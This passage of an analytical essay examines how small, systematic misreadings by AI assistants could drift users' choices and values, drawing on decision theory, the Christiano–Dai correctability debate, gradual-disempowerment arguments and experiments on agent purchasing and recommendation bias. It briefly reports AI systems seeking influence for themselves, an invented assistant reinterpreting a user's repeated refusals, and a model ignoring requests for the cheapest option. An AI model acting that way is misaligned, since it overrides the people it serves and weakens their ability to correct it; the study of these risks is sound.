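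Dai then took up a question from Armstrong's post about whose corrections the assistant should follow. If it follows the user as they were at the start, nothing pulls a user who has since been misled back to their original view. If it follows the user as they are now, the basin of attraction moves whenever the assistant influences them. Christiano chose the current user and wanted the assistant to influence people's values only in ways they would want. Dai objected that even small errors in the assistant's understanding of those wishes "could snowball into large amounts of value drift", and that many users have only a vague idea of how they want their values to develop.

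Christiano accepted that correctability doesn't solve this problem but considered it less urgent. He pointed out that people make moral mistakes without AI too, and that an assistant that understands the danger can be careful about irreversible commitments. He also thought that changes in work, schooling, family ties and religion over the past few centuries might have altered people's values, in ways they did not endorse, more than AI will. Dai expected AI to have a greater effect than any other change in communications, because most contact between people might eventually pass through it. He also doubted that caution about values would work well if everything else were changing quickly.

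By the end they mostly disagreed about priorities. Neither offered measurements, and Christiano's historical comparison can support either side. If past changes moved people's values a long way without anyone choosing the direction, then large drift is possible, but AI need not be an unusual cause of it.

In *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022), Dai extended the objection. A person and a correctable assistant form one system, and that system will inherit the person's mistakes. Someone who likes advisers who agree with them, for example, may correct the assistant towards agreeing with them more. Dai argues that for the pair to end up with the right values, something must pull people's values back when they go wrong. But such a pull would also help assistants built in other ways, so correctability would lose part of its advantage over them.

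One commenter on the post guessed that the basin is wide in some directions and narrow in others. Another asked whether a series of steps that each seemed reasonable to people at the time could lead to a world that people today would be right to reject. Nobody in the discussion could say how to find out. In everyday life, a person's corrections probably pull the assistant back more strongly on spending than on friendships.

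### Differences too small to prefer

A user can correct only what they notice. In *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (1956), the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce described what choice looks like for someone who can't detect small differences. Economists usually assume that indifference is transitive, so that a person who is indifferent between *a* and *b*, and between *b* and *c*, is also indifferent between *a* and *c*. Luce dropped that assumption. In the simplest form of his model, which he called a semiorder, each option has a value *u*, and the person prefers *a* to *b* only if

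*u(a) > u(b) + t*

where *t* is a threshold. If *t* is 5 and three options are worth 0, 4 and 8, the person is indifferent between the first and second and between the second and third, yet prefers the third to the first.

Luce imagined a coffee drinker who prefers one cube of sugar to five, and a row of 401 cups that runs from one cube to five, each cup with a hundredth of a cube more than the one before. The drinker can't taste the difference between neighboring cups but can easily tell the first from the last. An assistant that moved along the row by one cup a day would take the drinker from one cube to five in 400 days, and the drinker would never taste a change from one day to the next.

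Luce also showed that a third option can reveal a difference too small to detect directly. If the drinker prefers *a* to *c* but is indifferent between *b* and *c*, then *a* must be better than *b*, even if the two taste the same. A drinker who kept making a cup by the original recipe could use it as the third option. Today's cup and yesterday's might taste identical, but if only today's is noticeably sweeter than the original, it must be sweeter than yesterday's.

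The model has a sharp threshold, whereas real people sometimes notice a small difference and sometimes miss it.

### The self-torturer

Even someone who can see the total drift may struggle to decide which step to object to. *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (1990), by the philosopher Warren Quinn, describes such a case.

A man agrees to wear a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and the current rises so little from one to the next that he can't feel the difference. Each week he may leave the dial where it is or turn it up one setting. Each increase earns him $10,000 and is permanent. At the start of every week he may try out any setting before the dial returns to where it was.

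At setting 0, moving to 1 looks like free money, and so does each later step. If he always takes the step he prefers, he eventually has a fortune but is in such pain that he would gladly give it all back to return to 0. Yet he can't name any step that made him noticeably worse off.

Quinn's solution was that the man should choose a reasonable place to stop before he starts and then keep to it, even though he will prefer to take one more step when he gets there.

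Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy, in *Self Torture and Group Beneficence* (1997), disputed the claim that single steps make no difference. If the man compared neighboring settings many times, somewhere along the dial he would have to report slightly worse pain on average at the higher one, because otherwise the top could not feel worse than the bottom. He can therefore treat each step as adding some expected pain and stop when the extra pain is no longer worth $10,000, so ordinary decision theory needs no revision.

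In *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2012), Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman proposed a different solution. The man wants to live without serious pain, and that project is vague, meaning that no exact setting separates success from failure. He may take any particular step, but he must not take so many that the project fails. Whether he acts rationally therefore depends on the whole series of steps and can't be judged from his preferences at each one.

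Someone who uses an assistant has an advantage over the self-torturer because most decisions leave room to turn back. But the self-torturer chooses every step himself and can try the original setting every Monday, while the woman doesn't know that small steps are adding up. If Arntzenius and McCarthy are right, she needs enough data to estimate very small effects. Quinn's plan and the vague projects of Tenenbaum and Raffman call instead for a limit on the total, such as a monthly budget. Telling the assistant to avoid unreasonable taxis would do little, because no single taxi is unreasonable.

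### The same drift seen from different baselines

In an illustrative model, an assistant moves someone's life one unit a day in the same direction. The person would correct the assistant if they noticed the change, but they only notice a gap of more than five units. Whether they notice depends on which earlier point they compare today with.

| What the person compares today with | Largest gap they would see if nobody stopped the drift | When they notice |
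|---|---|---|
| The start | No limit | Sixth day |
| A week earlier | 7 units | Sixth day |
| A memory that closes a tenth of the gap each day | Almost 10 units | Seventh day |
| A memory that closes a quarter of the gap each day | Almost 4 units | Never |
| Yesterday | 1 unit | Never |

The person catches the drift at the sixth step if they compare each day with a fixed baseline. If they compare each day with the day before, they never catch it, and after a year they are 365 units from where they began.

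The baseline can move, as long as it lags far enough behind for the drift over that period to exceed the threshold. Slower drift therefore requires a longer lag. At a hundredth of a unit a day, comparing with the previous week would never reveal the drift, and even comparing with the start would not reveal it until day 501.

The fixed baseline gives good support to Christiano's side. A person who keeps a record of the starting point and can correct the assistant never moves more than six units. If six units is small, correction works even when the individual errors are invisible.

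That protection is incomplete because a correction does not undo the effects of earlier decisions. A correction on the sixth day stops the assistant from going further, but the person is still six units from the start. Some of that distance is easy to recover, for example by taking the bus again. But money already spent is gone, and a friend who has stopped sending invitations may not start again after the assistant is corrected.

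People may also reset their baseline when they make a correction. If the woman says "no more than this" after six units, and a different small error begins the next month, she could drift another six before she objects again. Ten such episodes in the same direction would take her 60 units from where she started, even though she corrected the assistant every time.

A correction may also be too narrow. Suppose she sees a large taxi bill and tells the assistant to book fewer taxis. It may learn only that she dislikes taxis and continue to overvalue her time when it chooses flights and deliveries. To fix these errors together, she or the assistant has to work out that the separate bills have a common cause.

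### Evidence that baselines move

The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described moving baselines in a well-known paper, *Anecdotes and the Shifting Baseline Syndrome of Fisheries* (1995). He argued that fisheries scientists treat the size and variety of fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal, and measure later losses from that point. By the time the next generation starts work, stocks have fallen further, and the lower level becomes the new normal. As a result, scientists gradually come to accept the disappearance of species and set recovery targets that are too low.

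Pauly's article is a short essay that relies on anecdotes, which he thought scientists should take more seriously as records of earlier abundance, so it describes a plausible pattern without measuring how common it is. In his account, the baseline moves mainly because new people replace old ones, so the essay is weak evidence about a woman who has had her assistant for two years and can still remember life before it. It applies better to organizations, where a new employee may know only the letters, suppliers and meeting habits that an assistant has already shaped. It applies best to a culture, where some people will eventually have grown up with assistants and have no earlier period of their own to compare with.

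How quickly one person's baseline moves is a separate empirical question, as is how large a change they can miss.

### When a changed preference still counts as an error

People may come to like the choices the assistant has drifted toward. After a year of spending slightly more to save time, the woman might come to value an hour at $21. The assistant's estimate would then be correct, and a test at the end of the year would show no error. If she is content and understands her situation, it isn't obvious that anything has gone wrong.

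This is a serious objection, because people's preferences change all the time and often for the better. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research showing that people come to value an option more after choosing it, especially when their original preference was weak. Preferences also change with age, circumstances and the tools people use. An assistant that prevented all change would stop people from acquiring new tastes. Kanwal and Tran conclude that developers can't eliminate an AI's influence on preferences, so they should aim to govern it.

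Deciding which changes are acceptable is harder. Kanwal and Tran describe earlier work by Micah Carroll and colleagues, who showed that existing methods of training AI already favor preferences from different moments in a person's history. Systems that learn from demonstrations favor early preferences, while those that learn from people's ratings after an interaction favor later ones. Carroll and colleagues considered a cautious rule that allows an AI to act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person might come to have. Doing nothing always satisfies this rule, so in practice an AI following it would often do nothing.

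Kanwal and Tran suggest several limits on what an assistant may do. One of them, reflective endorsement, requires that the person approve of the whole course of events when they look back from the end. This rules out changes people regret, such as an evening habit they wish they had never formed, but it can't rule out a change that also altered the standard they judge it by, because they will be judging by the new standard.

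Another limit, bounded influence, covers some of those cases. It compares the person's preferences with those they would probably have had under some reference policy, such as minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor. It caps both the gap between the two at every moment and the sum of the gaps over time. In the model with one unit of drift a day, a cap of five on the momentary gap would stop the assistant on the sixth day, even if the person were perfectly happy. The gaps add up as 1 + 2 + 3 and so on, so they would exceed a cap of 100 on the total on the fourteenth day. Kanwal and Tran describe the momentary cap as a limit on the speed of change, but their formula measures distance from the reference path, so the cap also catches slow drift.

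Either cap requires estimating what the person would have wanted without the assistant, which gets harder the longer they use it. A commenter on *How to prevent “aligned” AIs from unintentionally corrupting human values?* makes the same point about whole societies, where the values people would have had without AI become harder to work out as people and AI systems influence one another. The commenter adds that the same change can count as corruption under one ethical system and improvement under another. Kanwal and Tran also accept that the reference path may be bad, as it might be for someone with an addiction, and that staying close to it would then do no good.

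Endorsement alone therefore can't settle whether a changed preference is an error. How the preference changed is better evidence. If the person who eats only at familiar restaurants has tried new ones recently and finds them tiring, their taste has changed and the assistant should follow it. If they prefer familiar places only because they haven't seen an alternative for eight months, the preference may disappear after a few evenings elsewhere. One can also ask whether the person would have agreed to the process if it had been described to them at the start. Many people would agree to an assistant that gradually introduces them to better music, but fewer would agree to one that gradually loses touch with their brother on their behalf, even if told they would stop minding.

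Some errors remain errors however the user's preferences change, because they affect other people. The brother still gets fewer calls, and a restaurant that closed after a million assistants made the same small mistake stays closed even if every diner now prefers the chain.

### Larger arguments about gradual loss of control

Several writers have argued that AI could lead to a bad outcome for humanity without a sudden disaster. Their arguments resemble the claim about small misreadings, but most of the steps in them do not depend on unnoticed errors about values.

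In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), Christiano himself described a slow failure he called "going out with a whimper." In his scenario, machine learning makes it easier to achieve whatever people can measure. Raising someone's reported satisfaction is easier than helping them live well, and reducing reported crime is easier than preventing crime. At first, people notice when a measure goes wrong and replace it. As AI systems take over more of the economy and get better at improving the measures, people find it harder to understand what is happening and fix it, and countries that slow down fall behind.

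In Christiano's story, the gap between measure and goal is a systematic error that many people share, so the errors lean the same way. But they need not be small or unnoticed. He expects people to see many of them and patch them for a while. Correction fails later because the world has become too complicated and anyone who stops falls behind competitors. The second half of his essay describes AI systems that seek influence for themselves, a motive that an intent-aligned assistant doesn't have even when it misjudges the value of an hour.

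*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed human workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to people. A company replaces staff because its competitors have done so, and a state that collects its revenue from AI-run businesses depends less on its citizens' consent. Losing influence in one area then makes it harder for people to resist losing it in another. They may eventually lose their influence permanently without any AI system seizing power.

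This could happen even if each company's AI knew exactly what its managers wanted and did it. The managers could see the trend and dislike it, yet still be unable to stop it alone.

Critics of the argument doubt that people would lose control if their AI systems really served them. Shareholders would still own the companies, voters could still vote, and both could ask a capable assistant whether they were losing influence and what to do about it. Retired people show that a group can stop working and keep a good deal of political power. Supporters can reply that retired people live in states that still depend on workers, and that good advice to individuals doesn't ensure that they will act together.

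Small misreadings matter more to this dispute than to the original argument, because the critics' answer relies on the advice that assistants give. If millions of people ask assistants built on the same model whether they are giving up too much control, and the model slightly overestimates how much people value convenience, it will reassure too many of them. The drift that Kulveit and colleagues describe would then continue for longer, although the misreading did not cause it.

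A 2026 version of the argument applies to a single user. When an assistant gives good advice, the user trusts it more and sees less reason to work things out alone. They then delegate more, get less practice and find delegation even more attractive. One objection is that people have always handed over tasks, and few miss being able to read a paper map. But a map only helps with navigation, and a traveler with a bad one discovers the mistake on reaching the wrong town. A general assistant can take over almost any kind of choice and may never fail badly enough to make its user suspicious. This loop occurs even if the assistant understands the user perfectly. If the assistant does misread the user in small ways, the loop makes those misreadings harder to spot by gradually weakening the user's judgment.

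*Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction* (Yao, 2026) describes a loop in which misreading has a larger role. An assistant infers more than the user stated, and its reply stays in the conversation as evidence for its next inference. Over time, it relies more on its own earlier conclusions and less on what the user has just written. The replies also become more familiar and better suited to the user, so the user's experience may improve while the drift gets worse.

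Yao illustrates this with an invented scene. A tired employee tells an assistant late at night that they don't want to write a report due the next morning. The assistant knows from earlier conversations that the employee fears losing their job. It treats each refusal as a sign that it should make the report easier, and keeps suggesting ways to finish it. The employee eventually gives in, completes the report in half an hour and feels rather proud, which makes them trust the assistant more.

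The scene describes a way for correction to fail even when a user speaks up repeatedly. The employee said no several times, and the assistant interpreted those refusals based on what it believed the employee really wanted. A correction can't fix that belief if the assistant uses the same belief to interpret the correction. The scene is not evidence that assistants behave like this, and many people would be grateful for the push.

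## Experiments on the choices agents make for people

The fifty-cent bias of the woman's assistant is invented, but several research groups have measured what real agents choose for people. In most of their experiments, the choices lean in a consistent direction. That direction can change with the information the agent has about the person, and even with whether it picks a dozen films at once or one at a time.

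### Popular pages and narrower interests

In *The Basic B**** Effect*, Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025) looked at whether a person's choices become less distinctive (more like everyone else's) or less diverse (narrower in range) when an agent chooses for them.

The first study used the Facebook records of 1,000 American users, who had shared their profiles with a research application between 2007 and 2012. For each user, the researchers took 100 pages the user followed, such as those of a singer or a newspaper, and randomly sorted them into 50 pairs. OpenAI's GPT-4o then chose one page from each pair, once as a generic agent with no information about the user and once as a personalized agent. The personalized agent was given the user's age and gender, ten other pages they followed, and a 20-line description of the user that GPT-4o had written from their status updates.

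Distinctiveness is the reverse of popularity. In the dataset, 12,353 users followed the rapper Eminem and 69 followed Edith Piaf, so a set with more pages like Piaf's scores higher. Topical diversity describes how evenly a set spreads over categories such as music and sports. Its formula is

*H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …) / log k*

where each *p* is the share of pages in one category and *k* is the number of categories. A set that falls entirely into one category scores 0, an even spread scores 1, and a set split equally between two of four categories scores 0.5. Psychological diversity describes how much the pages differ in the average personality of their followers.

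Both agents produced less distinctive sets than the baseline. The researchers report the differences as Cohen's *d*, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of the scores. The drop was 0.21 for the generic agent and 0.08 for the personalized one. Topical diversity fell by 0.21 with the generic agent and by 0.31 with the personalized one, so knowing more about the user reduced the loss of distinctiveness but increased the loss of topical diversity. Psychological diversity rose slightly with the generic agent and fell slightly with the personalized one. By the usual conventions, all these effects are small.

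The first study's baseline is artificial because Matz and colleagues had no record of how users would have chosen between the two pages in each pair, so they picked one at random. Users followed both pages, so neither choice could be a mistake, and a user who had to choose might also have leaned towards the popular one. People in the second study did lean that way when they chose from a catalog, and their selections were less distinctive than random ones by 0.98. The first study therefore shows that agents' choices differ from random ones, but not that they differ from the choices users would make.

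These figures also don't give an error per decision. In the formula *eᵢ = b + rᵢ*, the bias *b* applies to a single choice, whereas the study compared scores for whole sets of up to 50 pages. As with the yearly totals, a small bias in each choice can look much stronger in the set. If a set's score were the plain average of 50 independent choices and all users had the same tastes, a *d* of 0.21 would correspond to a bias of only 0.03 standard deviations in a single choice. Real users differ, so the bias per choice could be larger, but the set scores don't show how large. Diversity has no value per decision because it is a property of the whole set.

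### Films, books and podcasts

The second study has a better baseline because its 348 participants made their own choices. They browsed catalogs of 150 films, 150 books and 150 podcasts and picked 10 to 15 items from each. Agents running on a later OpenAI model, GPT-5-mini, then picked the same number of items.

Some of these agents had no information about the participant. Others had a 20-line summary of the participant's past messages to ChatGPT. Another group was shown the items the participant had picked and had to choose more. In this study, psychological diversity means how much the descriptions of the chosen items differ in meaning, as measured by a language model.

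The table compares the agents' sets with the participants' own, again in *d*. A minus sign means that the agents' sets scored lower.

| What the agent knew, and how it picked | Distinctiveness | Psychological diversity | Topical diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, all at once | −2.20 | +0.29 | +0.29 |
| Nothing, one at a time | −2.44 | −0.15 | −0.80 |
| Summary of chats, all at once | +0.74 | −0.18 | −0.02 |
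| Summary of chats, one at a time | +0.57 | −0.42 | −0.16 |
| Past picks, all at once | −0.20 | −0.30 | −0.04 |
| Past picks, one at a time | +0.49 | −1.04 | −1.58 |

The generic agent chose far more popular items than people did, while the agent with the chat summary chose more obscure ones. A developer who added personalization to correct the first bias would have introduced the opposite one. The errors lean the same way within each design, as the claim about drift requires, but the study doesn't support a general rule that agents make people more conventional.

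The one-at-a-time results are more relevant to a personal assistant, which would rarely pick a dozen films at once. Diversity was lower in every design when the agents picked one at a time, though for the agent with the chat summary, the range of topics narrowed only slightly.

The agent that worked from past picks ended up with the narrowest sets. Each item it picked joined the list it consulted for the next pick. The same loop cut the hypothetical restaurant-goer's share of new places from 30% to 18% in a year. The loop can't be the whole explanation, because the generic agent kept no such list and its topical diversity also fell sharply. An agent that picks one item at a time may take the safest one left, whereas an agent that picks twelve together can notice that seven of them are thrillers.

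The one exception to the pattern of losses was the agent with past picks, which chose more distinctive items when it selected them one at a time. All these runs ended after about a dozen picks, so they can't show whether the narrowing would continue for months or soon level off.

Matz and colleagues also found that, with most of the personalized agents, participants with more unusual or varied tastes generally did not receive more unusual or varied selections. The main exception was the agent that worked from past picks and chose everything at once. The overall pattern fits the earlier calculation, in which errors were largest for people far from the average.

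ChatGPT had much less influence when participants made the final choice themselves. For some of them, it had sorted the catalog by general appeal or by what it expected them to like. The order had almost no effect on how popular or varied their picks were, although they could still see all 150 items and took time to browse. People may therefore keep most of their habits when they pick from a sorted list, but not when an assistant picks for them.

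Neither study measured whether people would have liked the agents' selections less than their own. Someone who always watches the same kind of film might be glad if an agent chose something more obscure.

### Dearer options for wealthier users

When an agent helps people make purchases, its biases can cost them money. Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Et Tu, Brute?*, tested whether agents recommend different things to different people who make the same request. They ran 325,000 trials with 13 models from four families. The users were 32 invented people, all named Alex, who differed in finances (high net worth or money trouble), employment, health, recent life events and neighborhood.

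Each Alex asked for a flight from Denver to Chicago, a health insurance plan or a doctoral program in computer science. The agent searched a fixed catalog of 200 options and recommended five. Depending on the trial, it could also look up the user's profile or read their email. The researchers subtracted the average price recommended to the 16 poorer users from the average for the 16 wealthier ones.

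Eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to wealthier users in every domain with reliable data. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest overall effect, with gaps of $198 for a flight and $284 a month for insurance. These figures are averages over four kinds of request, ranging from a neutral one to a request for the cheapest option.

The design makes it unusually clear that financial information caused the gaps. The two groups were balanced on the other four attributes, and the flight gaps shrank to less than $20 when the researchers blocked the financial information. Blocking other attributes mostly left the gaps in place and sometimes widened them. GPT-5.5's insurance gap rose from $122 to $171 a month when the researchers blocked the user's employment.

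The agents could also infer wealth from email, and the inference sometimes affected their choices more when they read fewer emails. Claude Opus 4.8's flight gap was $248 when it could open only two of a user's ten emails, and $59 when it could open all ten. The researchers suspect that the other emails dilute the signal. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the same pattern, and it opened both financial emails in 97% of the trials with a two-email limit. An assistant might therefore misread a new user more in its first weeks than later.

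The agents may be assuming that each user wants what wealthy people generally want. Some wealthy people do want the better seat, so the guess will often be right. For a frugal millionaire, it would err toward the better seat on every trip.

The errors also don't cancel across users. On average, wealthier users received recommendations for flights that cost $85 more than those recommended by an agent that knew nothing about them, while poorer users received recommendations for flights that cost $51 less. Recommended insurance cost $172 a month more for wealthier users and $14 less for poorer ones. With equal numbers in both groups, average recommended spending rises by $17 a flight and $79 a month for insurance. For graduate programs, the larger change was among poorer users, so the upward push may not extend to every kind of purchase.

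Switching to another company's model might not help much. The GPT, Gemini and Qwen models largely agreed on which of the 32 users should see expensive options, with correlations between 0.74 and 0.95. If those choices were wrong, the models seem to share the error.

Priyanshu and colleagues warn that the gap alone does not show that anyone is worse off. A wealthy traveler may prefer to pay more for a direct flight, and someone short of money may be grateful for a cheap flight. They therefore looked at what happened when users asked for the cheapest option.

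Gemini 2.5 Flash then recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthier users and $128 to poorer ones. The cheapest flight in the catalog cost $91. Listing five flights instead of only the cheapest would raise the average somewhat, but not to $336, so the model did not do what the user asked. The agents also rarely told users that they had weighed price against anything else.

The other two models in this comparison did much better, and a plain instruction removed most of the lean in both. GPT-5's gap was $21, compared with $107 overall, and Claude Opus 4.8's was $20, compared with $198 overall. This gives some support to Christiano's case for correctability. A numerical price limit worked even better, bringing the gap close to zero for most of the capable models, though again not for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

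### Which of these gaps a user could see

A user who asks for a flight to Chicago sees five flights, each with a price and a sensible explanation. The user cannot tell how their profile changed the list, because they do not see the list a poorer person received or the one an agent without their profile would have shown them.

The gaps for neutral requests are therefore almost impossible for users to notice, even though some are large. The wealthier users' flights cost $85 more than those recommended by an agent with no personal data. The invented woman, who complains about errors over $20, would object to an $85 overspend if she recognized it as one. Errors usually go unnoticed because they are small, but a large error can also go unnoticed if the user has nothing to compare it with.

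A request for the cheapest flight is easier to check, since anyone can sort the fares on a travel site and find the one for $91, but doing so takes some of the time that the agent was supposed to save. A price limit is easier still, because the user already knows the limit and can see that a $240 ticket exceeds $200. This is a practical reason to give agents limits in dollars, regardless of how well the models obey them.

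Insurance is probably the hardest case. Plans differ in premiums, deductibles and coverage, so an expensive plan can look like a prudent one. If an agent picks a plan that costs $172 more a month, the user pays an extra $2,064 a year because of that one decision.

Each trial was a single request from an invented person, and the agents kept no memory between trials. The results show a bias that recurs under the same conditions, but not how much a real household would overspend, because a real person could reject all five flights or notice the total on a credit card bill.

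### Showing an agent what one wants, or telling it

Unlike the experiments so far, *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compares an agent's individual choices with what the same person chose in the same situation. The 267 participants, all American adults, first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, for example a certain payment or a chance of a larger one. They then wrote instructions for an agent that would make similar choices for them, with real money at stake. Finally, they made 13 new choices themselves, without knowing that the researchers would compare these with the agents' choices.

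The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5. One agent was given the participant's earlier choices and matched 74% of the new ones. Another was given only the written instructions and matched 71%. An agent with no information about the participant matched 65%, so most of the agreement came from the model's general predictions about people. Information about the individual raised the match rate by six to nine percentage points.

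The agent with past choices mismatched a quarter of participants' choices overall, but many of the lotteries were deliberately hard to choose between, and it matched 99% of choices on the easy ones. A standard economic model fitted to the same earlier choices matched 75% overall, which suggests that some of the mismatches arose because participants chose inconsistently. The match rate also doesn't show whether an agent's errors consistently favour safer or riskier lotteries. An agent that errs in both directions equally often could score the same as one that always errs towards safe lotteries, but only the second would steadily change how much risk a person takes.

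Written instructions did worse mainly because people found it hard to describe their own preferences. Claude could turn the same 13 choices into written instructions that worked about as well as the choices themselves, with a match rate of 73%. Participants wrote much shorter instructions and more often mentioned the "highest" prize and the "chance" of winning, while Claude more often mentioned "expected value". An agent given no description needed only two well-chosen examples of past choices to do as well as one given the average participant's instructions.

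The difficulty was greatest for people whose choices departed from standard theory. Under that theory, someone who prefers a sure $40 to an 80% chance of $60 should also prefer a 25% chance of $40 to a 20% chance of $60, but many people switch. With each additional pattern of this kind in a participant's first choices, the match rate fell by about four points for the agent with written instructions and by less than three for the agent with past choices.

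This matters for correction, because a correction is usually a written instruction too. The woman might tell her assistant that she minds spending money, while the assistant has a year of receipts that suggest otherwise. Which one it follows could depend on the model. Ellis and Huang gave agents both kinds of information. When the two favored different lotteries, Claude followed the written instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time.

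Participants were also poor judges of which agent understood them better. They had to choose one of the two to decide for them before seeing any of its choices. Excluding ties, 56% chose the better agent, which is not reliably different from chance. Most chose the agent they believed was at least as good, but their beliefs were often wrong. People who can't tell which of two assistants understands them better may also not know when an assistant needs correcting.

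### Badges, defaults and the order of options

An agent's choices also depend on how a website presents the options. A nudge is a design feature, such as a "best seller" badge, that steers people without removing any option. If an agent gives a badge more weight than its user would, it is misjudging what the user cares about, and it may do so on every site that uses badges.

In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 17 models shop on a simulated website. Each agent chose between two similar products, and the researchers varied the labels. They gave the same 50 pairs of products to 30 people. A higher customer rating made people 5 percentage points more likely to choose a product. For 14 of the 17 models, the increase was more than 30 points, and for one it was 81.

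The human figures are rough because so few people took part, and only the effect of nudges was statistically reliable. It is also hard to call the rating result an error, because the agents had no information about what the user wanted, and choosing the better-rated of two similar products is reasonable. The choice becomes a misreading when the user cares little about other customers' opinions.

Only some models were easier to nudge than people, despite the headline finding that agents are easier to sway. A label such as "best seller" or a recommendation from a review site raised people's chance of choosing the product by 9.9 percentage points. Eight models responded more strongly than that, including Claude Sonnet 4 at 37 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 31, and nine responded less strongly. The effects on models were larger when the two products had the same rating and price, reaching 62 points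 for GPT-4o, but the researchers had no human figures for that condition.

Suppose a shop puts badges on products that cost $2 more than the alternatives. If a badge raises the agent's chance of choosing the more expensive product by 30 percentage points, the agent spends an extra 60 cents per purchase on average. If it raises the chance by 10 points, as it does for people, the extra cost is 20 cents. The woman would lose that 20 cents even if she shopped for herself, so using the agent costs her another 40 cents. If the shop put its badges on cheaper products instead, the agent's stronger response would save her money.

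The order of the products is the clearest source of error, since it has nothing to do with what anyone wants. GPT-4.1 Nano almost always chose the first product listed. Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to choose the second, as did most models when the ratings were equal. These errors are random if the order is random, but if a shop always lists its most profitable products in the same place, the errors tend in one direction.

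The agents in this experiment overreacted to users' stated preferences. When the researchers added that the user was on a tight budget, price dominated the decision and ratings lost most of their influence. Cherep and colleagues compare these statements to switches. In the earlier example, then, the woman's correction may not simply remove her assistant's fifty-cent error. If she says she minds spending money, the assistant may start choosing the cheapest product every time and misread her in the opposite direction. She might notice that sooner, though, because the change would be abrupt.

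Agents can also give too much weight to a preselected option. In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, an earlier study by Cherep, Pattie Maes and Nikhil Singh, most models accepted a default more often than people did. Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted the default only when given examples of human choices to follow. Two people with the same tastes could therefore have a default accepted for one and rejected for the other because they use different products.

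*The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) recommends that researchers track, among other things, the diversity of models people use. In the experiments, models differed in how defaults and product order affected their choices, so diversity could keep those effects from pushing people's choices in the same direction. It would do less about the tendency to show wealthy people more expensive flights, which several model families share.

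Newer models may be less easily swayed, but not reliably. In *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges* (Cherep and colleagues, 2026), agents could pay to uncover information before choosing a prize. Defaults, suggestions and highlighting affected the models far more than they affected people, and pushed agents towards worse payoffs as well as better ones. Some recent models that reason at length came closer to human levels of sensitivity in some settings, but they used considerable computation. Asking models to reason step by step or showing them examples of human choices did not reliably help.

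### Delegation that made outcomes more varied

*Agentic Interactions* (2026), by Alex Imas, Kevin Lee and Sanjog Misra, found that outcomes were, if anything, more spread out when AI agents negotiated for people than when people negotiated for themselves. If agents pulled everyone towards the same choices, the outcomes should have been more alike.

Participants wrote instructions for two agents, one to buy a used Toyota and one to sell it. The seller could trade the car in elsewhere for $18,000, and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so the two sides were bargaining over the $4,000 difference. Participants could run as many practice negotiations as they wanted before submitting their instructions. Other participants negotiated in person over the same car.

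The outcomes depended heavily on who wrote the instructions. According to Imas and colleagues, the writers' personal characteristics explained about 17% of the variation in outcomes, and the content of the instructions explained 63%. Although the agents had no access to the writers' characteristics, a writer's gender and personality helped predict how well an agent did, sometimes in the opposite direction from negotiations between people.

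This is good evidence that delegation doesn't have to make everyone alike. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) interprets it to mean that instructions carry human differences into what agents do. The contrast with the Facebook study probably has much to do with how much the person contributed. The negotiators wrote and tested a whole strategy, while the generic agent in the Facebook study had no information about its user and defaulted to whatever was popular.

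But more varied outcomes aren't necessarily more faithful to what people want. Everyone in the car experiment had the same goal, to get as much of the $4,000 as possible, and was paid accordingly. Since they all wanted the same thing, the differences in price largely reflect how well they could put that goal into words, a skill that Imas and colleagues call machine fluency. Better models made little difference to the result.

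Such an error could still be systematic for one person. If someone's instructions make the agent concede too early, they would lose a little in every negotiation that uses those instructions, and the losses would add up like the fifty cents. Across many people, the errors would go in different directions because each person writes different instructions. A whole culture would therefore be less likely to shift the same way, but the errors could widen the gap between people who are good at instructing agents and people who are not. Some designs rely less on this skill. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, for instance, Claude interviewed each volunteer, and their answers became the agent's instructions.

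## Experiments on whether people notice a worse result

If an agent tends to choose expensive flights, its user can still object when the bill arrives, but only if they notice a problem. Several experiments have tested whether people notice when they are given a worse result than they could have had, or the opposite of what they chose.

### A market run by agents

Anthropic ran Project Deal for a week in December 2025 and published the results in April 2026. Sixty-nine employees in its San Francisco office each had $100 to spend and let Claude agents buy and sell belongings for them. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the company's Slack without asking anyone for approval.

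Four copies of the market ran in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. The employees did not learn which market was real, or how the markets differed, until they had filled in a survey about the results of all four. The real market was one of the two that used only Opus. It produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people then met to exchange the goods.

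Opus got better prices than Haiku. For the same item, it earned $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12 and the average about $20. One broken folding bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. The agents chose which deals to make, so if Opus also found better opportunities, these figures may overstate its skill at bargaining.

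The employees' ratings barely reflected this. On a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), they rated the fairness of Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. If the ends of the scale stand for buyer and seller, an advantage in both roles would cancel out in that average, so satisfaction is the better measure. People were 0.22 points more satisfied with Opus's deals on a seven-point scale, but the uncertainty ranges from about 0.3 points in Haiku's favor to 0.7 in Opus's.

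### What 28 rankings can settle

The survey also asked people to rank the four bundles of things their agents had bought and sold. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. Of these, 17 ranked the Opus bundle higher and 11 ranked the Haiku bundle higher.

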